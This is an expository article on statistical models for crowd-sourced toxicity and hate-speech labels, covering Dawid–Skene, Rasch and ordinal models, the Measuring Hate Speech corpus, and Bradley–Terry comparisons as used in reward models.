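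Someone who knew the error tables could calculate the probable class of any comment with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{class } c \mid \text{ratings}) \propto \pi_c \prod_j e_j(c, y_j)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of all comments in class $c$, and $e_j(c, y_j)$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the answer $y_j$ to a comment of that class. Someone who knew the classes could instead fill in the tables by counting. Dawid and Skene knew neither the classes nor the tables, so they estimated each in turn with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which they called "slow but sure". The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the classes, usually from the votes. It counts each rater's errors against that guess to fill in the tables, uses the tables to recalculate the class probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

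Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the model overrules a majority. To restate it for toxicity, suppose 20% of comments are toxic. The first rater flags 75% of toxic comments and 40% of the others, the second 65% and 30%, and the third 90% and 20%. The first two flag a comment and the third does not. Multiplying each class's base rate by the probabilities of the three raters' responses gives $0.2\times0.75\times0.65\times0.10=0.00975$ for "toxic" and $0.8\times0.40\times0.30\times0.80=0.0768$ for "not toxic". The probability that the comment is toxic is therefore 0.11. The first two raters flag many harmless comments, while the third rarely misses a toxic one.

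The same arithmetic discounts careless raters. If someone says "toxic" 90% of the time whatever the comment, both products gain the same factor and the answer has no effect. A rater with a strong but consistent bias still provides information, even if they seldom agree with anyone. The method needs most raters to be better than chance, because otherwise, as Passonneau and Carpenter point out, it cannot tell truth from lies. They tested it on word meanings, with up to 25 crowd raters per sentence. It assigned most labels with high certainty, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly, and the crowd cost less than half as much as trained raters.

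Many later models vary this design. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) tested six models on four datasets, and they describe such models as better than majority voting at recovering reference labels. Recovering reference labels is a good test when those labels exist, as they may for the meaning of a word, but part of the dispute over the mayor comment is whether it has one right label.

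The Dawid–Skene model's error tables count any departure from the estimated class as error, even if the rater answered carefully and would give the same answer next month. Suppose most raters flag only slurs and threats, and a minority also flags personal insults. By the majority's standard, 10% of comments are toxic. Majority raters flag 90% of the toxic comments and 5% of the rest, while minority raters flag 95% of the toxic comments and 40% of the rest. Two raters of each kind judge the mayor comment, and only the two minority raters flag it. The at-least-half rule labels it toxic, but the Dawid–Skene model gives a 0.7% probability that it is toxic. If the minority raters had made up most of the pool, the estimated classes would have followed their standard instead.

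### Severity on a common scale

Educational testers have long treated a strict examiner differently. They assume that strict and lenient examiners use the same scale with the bar at different heights, so that a low mark from a strict examiner and a higher one from a lenient examiner can describe the same essay. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the basic model for tests in 1960, and John Linacre added a term for the examiner in the late 1980s. The result is the many-facet Rasch model:

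$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n-\delta_i-\alpha_j-\tau_k$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ the higher of two neighbouring answers to a survey question, such as "strongly agree" rather than "agree". A higher comment score, $\theta_n$, raises those odds, and higher values of the other three terms lower them. Question difficulty, $\delta_i$, is high when a comment must be extreme to get a high answer, as with a question about calls for genocide. Rater severity, $\alpha_j$, is high when the rater is reluctant to give high answers. The threshold, $\tau_k$, is specific to the higher answer, since people may readily choose "agree" over "neutral" but seldom "strongly agree" over "agree".

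With only two answers, the probability of a flag is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_n-\delta_i-\alpha_j-\tau)}}$$

Suppose a comment has a score of 1, and question difficulty and threshold are both 0. A rater with a severity of −1 flags it with probability 0.88, because score minus severity is 2. A rater with a severity of +1 flags it with probability 0.50, because the difference is 0. Four of the lenient raters would produce 3.5 flags on average and four of the severe raters would produce 2, although the comment's score is 1 in both cases.

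With three answers, the probabilities also depend on the thresholds between adjacent answers. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a rater of severity 0 labels the same comment "disagree" with probability 0.06, and "neutral" or "agree" with probability 0.47 each. The last two are equally likely because the comment's score equals the threshold between them.

If one person answers the same question about two comments, $\delta_i$, $\alpha_j$ and $\tau_k$ appear in both equations and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The difference in log-odds is then $\theta_1-\theta_2$, whoever the rater is. Under this model, low agreement is not a fault in itself, since a lenient rater and a severe one should often disagree, but the model requires each rater to apply their own standard consistently.

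### Rasch models and more flexible ones

Other item response models add parameters. The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, gives each question a slope $a_i$, also called its discrimination:

$$P(\text{answer}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_n-b_{ik})}}$$

A question with a steep slope sharply separates comments just above the threshold $b_{ik}$ from those just below it. The Rasch model gives every question the same slope.

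The usual argument for extra parameters is that a model should describe the data. If raters answer one question carefully and another almost at random, a model with equal slopes gives both answers equal weight. Giving each rater a slope too would reduce the weight of careless raters without removing them. For questions with two answers, the Rasch model is a graded response model with every slope fixed at 1, so the restriction looks needless.

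Supporters of Rasch models value the restriction to equal slopes. If two questions have a threshold of 0 but slopes of 2 and 0.5, a comment with a score of 1 is flagged with probability 0.88 on the first and 0.62 on the second. For a comment with a score of −1, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.38. The first question is more likely to flag hateful comments and less likely to flag mild ones, so the questions have no fixed order, and a comparison of comments depends on which questions the raters answered. Andrich (1998) argues that estimating slopes destroys the invariance that measurement requires, although he accepts that many datasets do not show equal slopes at first. *Validity and assessment* (Bond, 2003) presents the Rasch model as a prescription for what measurement would look like if social scientists achieved it. When data don't fit, a Rasch researcher therefore looks for the fault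 in the questions or the raters. In *Understanding resistance to the data-model relationship in Rasch's paradigm*, Andrich (2002) even argues that the case for the models does not depend on their accounting for any data set.

*Controversy and the Rasch model* (2004) traces the dispute over Rasch models to whether they are a special case of item response models or something essentially different. The two kinds of model behave differently when there are three or more answer categories. Andrich shows in *Distinctive and incompatible properties of two common classes of IRT Models* that if ratings fit a Rasch model, they no longer fit it after a researcher merges two categories. In the graded response model, merging two categories removes a threshold and leaves the others unchanged. Andrich's result is awkward for Rasch users because merging categories is a common way to improve fit.

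If researchers using the Rasch approach change the questions and remove raters until the model fits, the fit is no longer much evidence for the model. This is a particular risk with subjective ratings, and it is greatest when the removed raters understood the construct differently.

### Building the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The largest test of the Rasch approach on crowd labels began at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) wanted to place comments on a continuous scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide. They first described eight levels of speech and chose a reference set of comments with examples of each.

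Between March and August 2019, the team gathered comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They estimated that under 1% of online comments are hate speech, so a random sample would have contained very little. They trained two preliminary models on 4,000 labelled comments, used them to sort the collection by likely content, and sampled heavily from the categories likely to contain hate speech or support for a targeted group.

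US raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered ten questions about each comment. Those who saw no identity group in a comment answered only the sentiment question. Nine questions had five answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or similar, and the tenth asked directly whether the comment was hate speech. The team later merged options that raters did not use consistently. For each question, the table gives the number of options left after merging, the estimated difficulty, and a fit statistic called infit.

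| Question about the comment | Answers left | Difficulty | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5 | −2.62 | 1.04 |
| Disrespect | 5 | −2.26 | 0.94 |
| Attacking or defending | 4 | −1.10 | 1.05 |
| Insult | 4 | −0.94 | 0.96 |
| Inferior or superior status | 2 | −0.51 | 1.04 |
| Dehumanisation | 2 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| Humiliation | 3 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Hate speech, yes or no | 2 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Call for violence | 2 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
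| Call for genocide | 2 | 3.11 | 0.85 |

The difficulties are in the same units as the comments' scores. For a comment with a score of 1, a rater of severity 0 has a 0.60 probability of answering "yes" for dehumanisation and a 0.11 probability of answering "yes" for genocide.

Infit compares how far the answers fall from the model's predictions with how far they should fall by chance:

$$\text{infit}=\frac{\sum(\text{answer}-\text{expected answer})^2}{\sum\text{expected variance}}$$

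A value of 1 means the answers are exactly as random as the model predicts. All ten questions fell between 0.85 and 1.10, well inside the usual range of 0.7 to 1.3.

To estimate rater severity, the team needed different raters to judge some of the same comments. Each rater judged 26 comments, 20 of them new and six from the reference set. Four raters judged each new comment, and between 500 and 1,200 judged each reference comment. These overlaps linked all raters and comments in one network, with no two more than six steps apart.

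Kennedy and colleagues then used infit to judge the raters. Someone who clicks at random has a value well above 1, and someone who favours the same few answers may have one well below it. They removed raters with values above 1.9 or below 0.37. They also removed raters who saw an identity group in fewer than 20% of their comments, when at least 23% of each batch was known to mention one. Together these rules removed 24% of the raters. Infit does not distinguish a random clicker from a careful person with an unusual idea of hate speech, because both give answers that depart from the model's predictions. It could therefore exclude a rater who took offence at a different set of comments from other raters, though it would not exclude one who was only more severe.

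Published rater counts for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus differ. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters in the full corpus, and 39,565 comments and 8,472 raters after all the checks. Kennedy and colleagues also report 8,472 raters, but after checking only fit and identity flags, and 7,619 after further checks on location, speed and extreme severity. The public release has the same 39,565 comments but 7,912 raters, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*. Its 135,556 rows average 3.4 ratings per comment, so not every comment in the public data has four raters.

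Individual raters agreed poorly, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on every question before Kennedy and colleagues merged any answers. The comments' scores were more reliable, at 0.94 by the team's estimate, because each score combines several raters' answers to ten questions and adjusts for how severe each rater is. The average score rose with the level of the reference comments, as the team had predicted. But hostile comments scored close to dehumanising ones, and calls for violence scored close to calls for genocide, so raters distinguished fewer levels than the theory did. In 2020 the team placed counterspeech, which argues against hate, furthest from genocide, but in 2022 it put supportive speech there instead.

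Finally, Kennedy and colleagues trained neural networks to score new comments. One type predicted the continuous score directly from the text. Another took the text and a rater's severity, predicted that rater's answers to the ten questions, and converted them to a score using the Rasch model with its parameters fixed. The second type has the advantage of showing users which answers produced a high score. Sachdeva and colleagues note that it can also predict how a lenient or strict rater would respond, because severity is one of its inputs. Using RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, both types reached a correlation of about 0.84 with the raters' scores on unseen comments. Perspective API's toxicity score reached 0.66, though Jigsaw had built it to detect toxicity rather than hate speech.

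### A separate truth for each group

A severity estimate moves a rater's bar up or down for all comments alike. It cannot describe a group that finds different things offensive. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, return to hidden true classes but give each group of raters its own. The analyst first divides the raters, for example by age or gender. Every item then has one true label per group, and every rater has a competence $c_j$, the probability that they give their group's label. Otherwise they "spam", which means that they answer from habit, whatever the item:

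$$P(\text{answer } y)=c_j\,[\,y=T_{ig}\,]+(1-c_j)\,s_j(y)$$

Here $T_{ig}$ is the true label of item $i$ for group $g$, the bracket is 1 if the answer matches that label and 0 if not, and $s_j(y)$ is how often rater $j$ gives answer $y$ when spamming. With only one group, this is nearly the same as MACE, a 2013 model that many labelling teams use. NUTMEG estimates a different label for a group when several of its competent members dissent together, but counts the answer as spam when one unreliable member dissents.

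Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on synthetic data with known true labels. They simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and each of 500 items received five ratings. They varied how many items divided the groups and how often raters spammed. As more items divided the groups, majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two similar models recovered the minority's labels less accurately. NUTMEG recovered both groups' labels, though the minority's less well. Its estimates of rater competence correlated with true competence at 0.81, against 0.58 for MACE. An analyst using MACE could therefore mistake good raters who disagree with the majority for bad ones.

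Small groups remain a problem. Five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of raters, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10%. When raters are drawn at random from a large pool, a 10% minority will have no rater on 59% of items with five ratings each, and on 21% of items with 15. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group rather than just buying more ratings.

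These tests favour NUTMEG, because the synthetic raters behaved as the model assumes. For a harder test, Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that includes the raters' gender, age, race and education. They trained classifiers on labels from NUTMEG, MACE and majority voting, and on the raw ratings. They then checked how closely each classifier predicted the spread of answers in each group, using raters whose answers were not used in training. NUTMEG's labels gave the best predictions for politeness, but the methods did not differ significantly for offensiveness.

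Ivey and colleagues take the second result to mean that the groups did not differ systematically on offensiveness in this dataset. They also found examples on which members of the same group disagreed, such as encouraging remarks with vulgar words. NUTMEG allows only one true label per group, so it would treat a woman who consistently disagrees with other women much as Dawid–Skene treats a dissenting minority. It can preserve a difference of opinion only if the analyst has put the raters who disagree into different groups.

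### What the models need

The Rasch model requires all the questions to measure one dimension. Suppose hatefulness is really two separate properties, contempt and threat. A sneering comment and a coldly worded threat might then get the same score for different reasons, and adding more questions about insults would raise only the sneering comment's score. In the Berkeley data, the correlations between answers to different questions ranged from 0.31 to 0.93. All were positive, which suggests a shared dimension, but the most strongly correlated questions, on violence and genocide, are near-duplicates and could also form a second one.

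The same requirement means that each rater must apply a single severity to all items. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that raters were more likely to see hate speech in comments about their own racial group. A rater who does this applies one severity to those comments and another to the rest, and the average of the two is wrong for both. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling this bias because the word implies that the rater is departing from a correct answer.

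The models also assume that raters' answers are independent once the comment's score or class is fixed. If toxic and harmless comments are equally common, and five raters who are each right 80% of the time all flag a comment, the probability that it is toxic comes out at 0.999. But if all five reacted to the same missing context, they provide little more evidence than one rater, and the probability should be nearer 0.80. Dependence between raters tends to make the models overconfident, especially on items that mislead all raters in the same way.

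Answers in the Berkeley corpus are probably dependent on one another, because each rater answered up to ten questions about a comment in one sitting. A person who dislikes a comment may mark it as disrespectful, insulting and humiliating without thinking about each in turn. If all ten answers were copies of one reaction, the model would underestimate the rater's contribution to the error by a factor of about three. Kennedy and colleagues expect that the rater bundle model, which groups each rater's answers, would give a more accurate reliability than 0.94. If the reliability were lower, their network's correlation of 0.84 with the scores would be closer to the highest any predictor could reach, which is 0.97 for a reliability of 0.94 and 0.89 for a reliability of 0.80.

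Raters must also share items. Without overlap, the model cannot separate severity from the comments' scores, the same problem as with medical students who each have different supervisors. If two separate crowds label two separate sets of comments, adding 1 to every comment's score and every rater's severity in one set leaves all the predictions unchanged:

$$(\theta_n+1)-(\alpha_j+1)=\theta_n-\alpha_j$$

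An analyst can get around the gap by assuming the two crowds are equally severe on average. This is reasonable if workers were assigned at random, but not if one crowd lives in another country. The reference comments in the Berkeley design make the assumption unnecessary. Each severity estimate is still based on at most 26 comments rated in one sitting, so it reflects how severe the rater was that day and may not hold a month later.

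### Whether a good fit proves that the quantity exists

A good fit, like high agreement, does not prove validity. If raters answered all ten questions according to how much the vocabulary shocked them, the model could fit well, but its score would measure shock. Kennedy and colleagues count it as evidence of validity that the questions came out in the order of difficulty they had expected. This evidence is weak, because almost any theory predicts that raters will call more comments disrespectful than genocidal.

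The psychologist Joel Michell raises a more basic objection. Even if raters respond to hatefulness, its degrees may only be ordered, with no definite distances between them. The claim that an attribute is a quantity needs testing, and Michell accuses psychometricians of taking it for granted. Borsboom and Mellenbergh defended item response models in 2004 by arguing that the claim can't be tested separately from the rest of the model. Michell replied that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts, and pointed to the theory of conjoint measurement as a way to test the claim.

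Conjoint measurement uses only the order of the results to test whether each result increases with the sum of one amount for the comment and one for the question. Suppose comments A, B and C each get answers to questions X, Y and Z. If such amounts exist, and A draws at least as many flags on Y as B does on X, and B at least as many on Z as C does on Y, then A must draw at least as many on Z as C does on X. If no such amounts exist, this can fail. Most crowd datasets have too few ratings per comment for the test, but the reference comments in the Berkeley corpus have at least 500 each, which is enough to try it.

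Rasch distances also depend on how inconsistent raters are, which critics call the Rasch paradox. If a rater flags one comment 73% of the time and another 50% of the time, the comments lie one unit apart. If the rater became more careful and their random variation halved, the 73% would rise to 88% and the same comments would lie two units apart. A perfectly consistent rater would reveal only which comments were above their threshold, not how far apart they were. Removing the most hateful comments from a platform requires only their order, but a finding that a new policy lowered the average hate speech score by 0.3 relies on the distances.

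## Whether the points on a rating scale are equally spaced

Most labelling teams number the answers to a question from 1 to 5 and average the numbers, without fitting a Rasch model. Averaging treats the step from "disagree" to "neutral" as the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", but raters who pick one of five phrases reveal only an order, not the size of the steps. If the steps are unequal, a comment's average depends partly on how the team numbered the answers.

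### Stevens's four types of scale

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four types by how freely a researcher can change the numbers without losing information. The type determines which calculations make sense.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Calculations it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any that keep the categories distinct | Counts, most common category | The identity group a comment mentions |
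| Ordinal | Order | Any that keep the order | Median, percentiles, rank correlation | "Disagree", "neutral", "agree" |
| Interval | Order and differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation, ordinary correlation | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | All of these, and percentage variation | Length |

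*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) explains the rule behind this table, which is that a statement is meaningful if no permitted change of the numbers can turn it from true to false. "20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C" is not meaningful, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. "The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C" is meaningful, because both rises are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. Stevens was less strict in practice than this rule suggests, and conceded that averages of ordinal data often lead to useful results.

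### How renumbering can reverse two comments

Suppose three raters score two comments for toxicity on a five-point scale. Comment A gets 3, 3 and 3, and comment B gets 2, 2 and 4. If the scale is only ordinal, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 describe the five answers just as well as 1 to 5, because they keep the same order.

| Comment | Answers | Mean, numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean, numbered 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 | Median answer |
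|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Third |
| B | 2, 2, 4 | 2.67 | 3.33 | Second |

A has the higher mean with the first numbering and B with the second. The median puts A higher both times.

A mean is the lowest number on the scale plus each step multiplied by the share of raters who got past it. If $s_k$ is the number given to answer $k$,

$$\text{mean}=s_1+\sum_{k=2}^{5}(s_k-s_{k-1})\,P(\text{answer}\ge k)$$

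All three of A's raters chose the third answer, while two of B's chose the second and one chose the fourth. B therefore has the higher mean if the gap between the third and fourth answers is more than twice the gap between the second and third. That is plausible if the second answer is "slightly rude", the third "rude" and the fourth "threatening".

Training a classifier on squared error builds in the same assumption. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of the ratings, which for comment B is 2.67 with the usual numbers (between the second and third answers) and 3.33 with the other numbers (between the third and fourth). Predicting the fourth answer when the rater chose the fifth gives a squared error of 1 with the usual numbers and 16 with the others, while confusing the first and second gives 1 with both.

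When Kennedy and colleagues trained a network to predict answers to their ten hate speech questions, they used a method that relies only on the order of the options. It splits a five-point answer into four yes-or-no predictions of whether the answer is at least the second option, at least the third, and so on. The resulting hate speech scores were no more accurate (correlation 0.841) than when the network treated the options as unordered categories (0.843). Neither method uses the distances between options, so the comparison doesn't show how much assuming equal steps would have reduced accuracy.

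When a label depends on whether a mean reaches a fixed value, the numbers assigned to the answers can change the label. If a team labels a comment toxic when its mean is at least 3, B is not toxic with the usual numbers but is toxic with the others. The team could instead label a comment toxic when at least half of its raters chose the third answer or higher. Only one of B's three raters did, so B is not toxic under either numbering. The at-least-half rule for Civil Comments works this way, so it does not depend on how the answers are spaced.

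### A continuous opinion cut into five answers

The ordered-probit model replaces equal steps with steps that it estimates. It supposes that each rater has an opinion on a continuous scale, which nobody observes, and that thresholds cut this scale into bands, one for each answer. If opinions about a comment follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of answer $k$ is the area under the curve between two thresholds:

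$$P(Y=k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a point. The bottom band has no lower limit, and the top band has no upper limit. The graded response model has the same form but uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one.

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) shows how to work out the thresholds from the share of people who give each answer. If 10% of people answer 1, the first threshold is at −1.28, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies below that point. If another 15% answer 2, the second threshold is at −0.67, which has 25% below it. If the average opinion then falls by 0.5 and the thresholds stay the same, about 22% of people will answer 1 and 21% will answer 2. In practice, software estimates the thresholds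 and the average opinions together.

The position of the thresholds between points on a scale can greatly affect ratings. In *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) simulated five ways of placing the thresholds on a five-point scale. The same opinion became a 3, a 4 or a 5, depending on the placement.

Thresholds can also make raters look sharply divided when their opinions form a single bell curve. Suppose the curve for a comment is centred on the middle of the scale, but the thresholds are at −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations, so the three middle answers have very narrow bands. Then 38% of raters choose 1, 38% choose 5, and only 8% choose each answer in between.

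Yes-or-no labels raise the same issue. The share of raters who call a comment toxic is on a ratio scale as a count of people, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of toxicity. If raters' opinions are normally distributed and all raters use the same threshold, raising the share from 50% to 60% takes a shift of 0.25 standard deviations in the average opinion, while raising it from 89% to 99% takes a shift of 1.10. Equal differences in a classifier's score between 0 and 1 may therefore correspond to very different changes in toxicity.

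### False alarms, misses and reversals

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which use answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". All 68 articles that analysed ordinal data used methods that assume the points on the scale are equally spaced. Liddell and Kruschke showed that these methods can find a difference that does not exist, miss one that does, or get the direction of a difference wrong.

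The errors arise because a mean rating depends on the spread of opinions as well as their average. The table gives four invented comments rated on a five-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Comment | Average opinion | Standard deviation of opinions | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| Q | 1.00 | 2.0 | 3.67 |
| R | 1.56 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| S | 1.20 | 2.0 | 3.79 |

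P and Q have the same average opinion but different mean ratings, so comparing means gives a false alarm. P and R have the same mean rating but different average opinions, so the comparison misses the difference. S has a higher average opinion than P but a lower mean rating, so the comparison reverses their order.

The thresholds in this example are equally spaced, so the distortion comes from the ends of the scale. Every opinion above 1.5 becomes a 5, however extreme it is. Comments that divide people draw more such opinions, so this lowers their mean ratings more.

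Real items differ in how spread out their ratings are. Taylor and colleagues describe ratings of how male or female a word seems, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Bridegroom" and "occurrence" both average close to neutral. Raters mostly agreed that "occurrence" is neutral but split over "bridegroom", which refers to a man and contains the word "bride".

The standard ordered-probit model would not correct the errors in the table, because it assumes the same spread for every item. Taylor and colleagues recommend a version that estimates both an average and a spread for each item. This version requires many ratings per item, and a typical comment in Civil Comments has four, which is too few to estimate both well.

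Liddell and Kruschke found the same errors when they analysed trends and interactions, where an interaction means an effect is larger in one group than in another. They also found no sure way to detect the errors from within an analysis that assumes equal steps.

Researchers in human-computer interaction still often assume that scale points are equally spaced. Syiem and Velloso took a random sample of papers from the field's main conference in 2024 and examined 94 that analysed ordinal data. Of the 527 statistical tests in these papers, 319 assumed equal spacing. About half of the 319 were tests such as the t-test, which are well known to work with means. The other 154 were tests that researchers often choose in order to avoid such assumptions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts each person's two ratings before it ranks the differences, so it treats a change from 1 to 2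 as equal to a change from 4 to 5. Only ten analyses used a model from the same family as ordered probit.

Assuming equal steps can also waste data. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordered-probit models to people's ratings of computer-written text and used the models to simulate experiments comparing two text-writing systems. An ordinal analysis detected a real difference more often than a linear one in every setting, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the linear analysis did with 100. The size of this advantage may not carry over to real ratings, because the simulated raters behaved exactly as the ordinal model assumes.

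Ferrante and colleagues studied a related problem in the evaluation of search engines. They replaced each value of a standard performance measure with its rank among all possible values, which makes the steps equal by construction. On average, this changed 25% of the decisions about which search engines differed significantly. Using ranks is also a choice of spacing, so the result shows how much the conclusions depend on spacing, but not which conclusions were right.

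### Answers that raters do not use in order

An ordered-probit model assumes that the answers are at least in the right order. Researchers can check this with the Rasch model because its thresholds don't have to rise from one answer to the next. Each threshold is the point at which two neighbouring answers are equally likely.

Suppose the threshold between "disagree" and "neutral" is 1 and the threshold between "neutral" and "agree" is −1, with rater severity and question difficulty both 0. A comment with a score of 0 gets "disagree" with probability 0.42, "neutral" with 0.16 and "agree" with 0.42. "Neutral" would be the most likely answer only if the comment's score were both above 1 and below −1, which is impossible. As comments become more hateful, the most likely answer therefore changes directly from "disagree" to "agree". Psychometricians call such thresholds disordered.

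The Measuring Hate Speech team found this problem in its own data. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports that the team cut the genocide question from five answers to two because its thresholds did not work properly for human raters. The team also merged answers on every other question except the two mildest, about sentiment and respect, and usually merged more on the extreme questions.

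The five answers thus worked best on the mildest questions and worst on the most extreme. One likely reason is that raters used them to express both how sure they were and how strongly a description applied. Kennedy and colleagues offered graded answers partly so that raters could express uncertainty. A rater who only "agrees" that a comment calls for genocide may mean that it probably does, rather than that the call is mild. On a question about respect, the same grades can describe how disrespectful a comment is.

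Disordered thresholds show only that too few raters chose some answer for it to be the most likely one anywhere on the scale. The raters may still have understood the order of the answers. Merging answers removes the problem but depends on the analyst's judgement. Kennedy and colleagues fitted their model four times, removing more of the poor raters and merging answers as they went. They counted 33 possible totals across the ten questions, but the merges that Sachdeva and Boudol list allow only 22, so the team may have merged answers in more than one way.

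Even when thresholds are in order, the distances between them can differ from one question to another. Sachdeva and colleagues chose a version of the Rasch model that allows for this, so the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" can vary by question. Anyone who averages the original five-point answers to the genocide question assumes that the scale has four equal steps, although the team reduced it to one step.

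### Choosing between two items

Raters can avoid numbered answers by choosing the more toxic of two comments. A strict rater and a lenient one may make the same choice even if they would have disagreed about which category each comment belongs in.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of such choices in 1927. It supposes that a rater's impression of a comment varies from one judgement to the next, following a normal distribution around the comment's own mean, and that the rater picks whichever comment seems more toxic at that moment. In the simplest version, all impressions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and are independent of one another:

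$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar formula in 1952, with a logistic curve:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each comment has a single score, which is the same for every rater and in every comparison. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in each case. Under the model, the odds of choosing A over C should then be 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1, which is 88%. If raters choose A over C only 75% of the time, no three scores reproduce all three results, and the distances between the fitted scores have no clear meaning.

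Even when a model fits the ratings well, the spacing depends on the model's formula. If raters choose one comment over another 73% of the time in one pair and 95% of the time in a second, the distance between the comments in the second pair is 3.0 times that in the first under the Bradley–Terry model, but 2.7 times under Thurstone's. It takes a lot of data to tell which model fits better. For example, if raters choose A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, they should choose C over A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 2,000 under Thurstone's model.

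The Bradley–Terry formula can also be written with $\pi=e^s$ in place of $s$, which gives $\pi_A/(\pi_A+\pi_B)$. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 then become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, but the predictions stay the same. Equal intervals in $s$ mean equal odds that the higher-scoring item in a pair is chosen. Treating them as equal differences in toxicity requires a further assumption, as it does for Rasch scores.

Disagreement between raters can make a Bradley–Terry model fit poorly even if each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three comments A, B, C from most to least toxic, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds rank A above B, two thirds rank B above C, and two thirds rank C above A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair.

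AI developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. Raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the scores $r$ to reduce

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

This formula uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the result, so the comparisons do not show whether a poem that scores 2 is as good as tax advice that scores 2.

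How much the spacing matters depends on how the scores are used. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers requires only their order, but training a chatbot to raise its average reward also depends on the distances between scores. Suppose one version of a chatbot always gives answers that score 1, while another's answers score 0 half the time and 2.5 the other half. The second averages 1.25, more than the first, but spacing the same ranking differently could give the first the higher average.

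Comparisons also don't establish whether a comment is toxic enough to remove, which a moderator needs to know. They only rank comments against each other.

### When averaging is safe

Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, defends using t-tests and similar methods on rating data, citing evidence of their robustness dating back to the 1930s. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* supports this with simulations in which such tests lost only modest power compared with tests on continuous data.

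This defence answers a narrower question than the one Liddell and Kruschke raise. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) separates concerns about measurement from the statistical assumptions of a test, which rarely include the type of scale. With enough raters, a t-test would correctly find that comment P has a higher mean rating than comment Q, even though the average opinion of the two comments is the same.

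Averaging is easier to defend for ranking comments. If every comment has the same thresholds between answers and the same spread of opinion, a higher average opinion makes higher ratings more likely, so the expected mean rating rises too, even if the points on the scale are unequally spaced. Taylor and colleagues accept that means are good enough for ranking items, but object to using them to measure how far apart items are.

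A researcher can also check a particular pair without a model. If at least as many of A's raters as B's chose the second answer or higher, and the same is true for the third, fourth and fifth, then B cannot have the higher mean however the answers are numbered, as long as their order is kept. In the first example, more of A's raters chose the third answer or higher, but more of B's chose the fourth or higher, so which had the higher mean depended on the numbers assigned to the answers.

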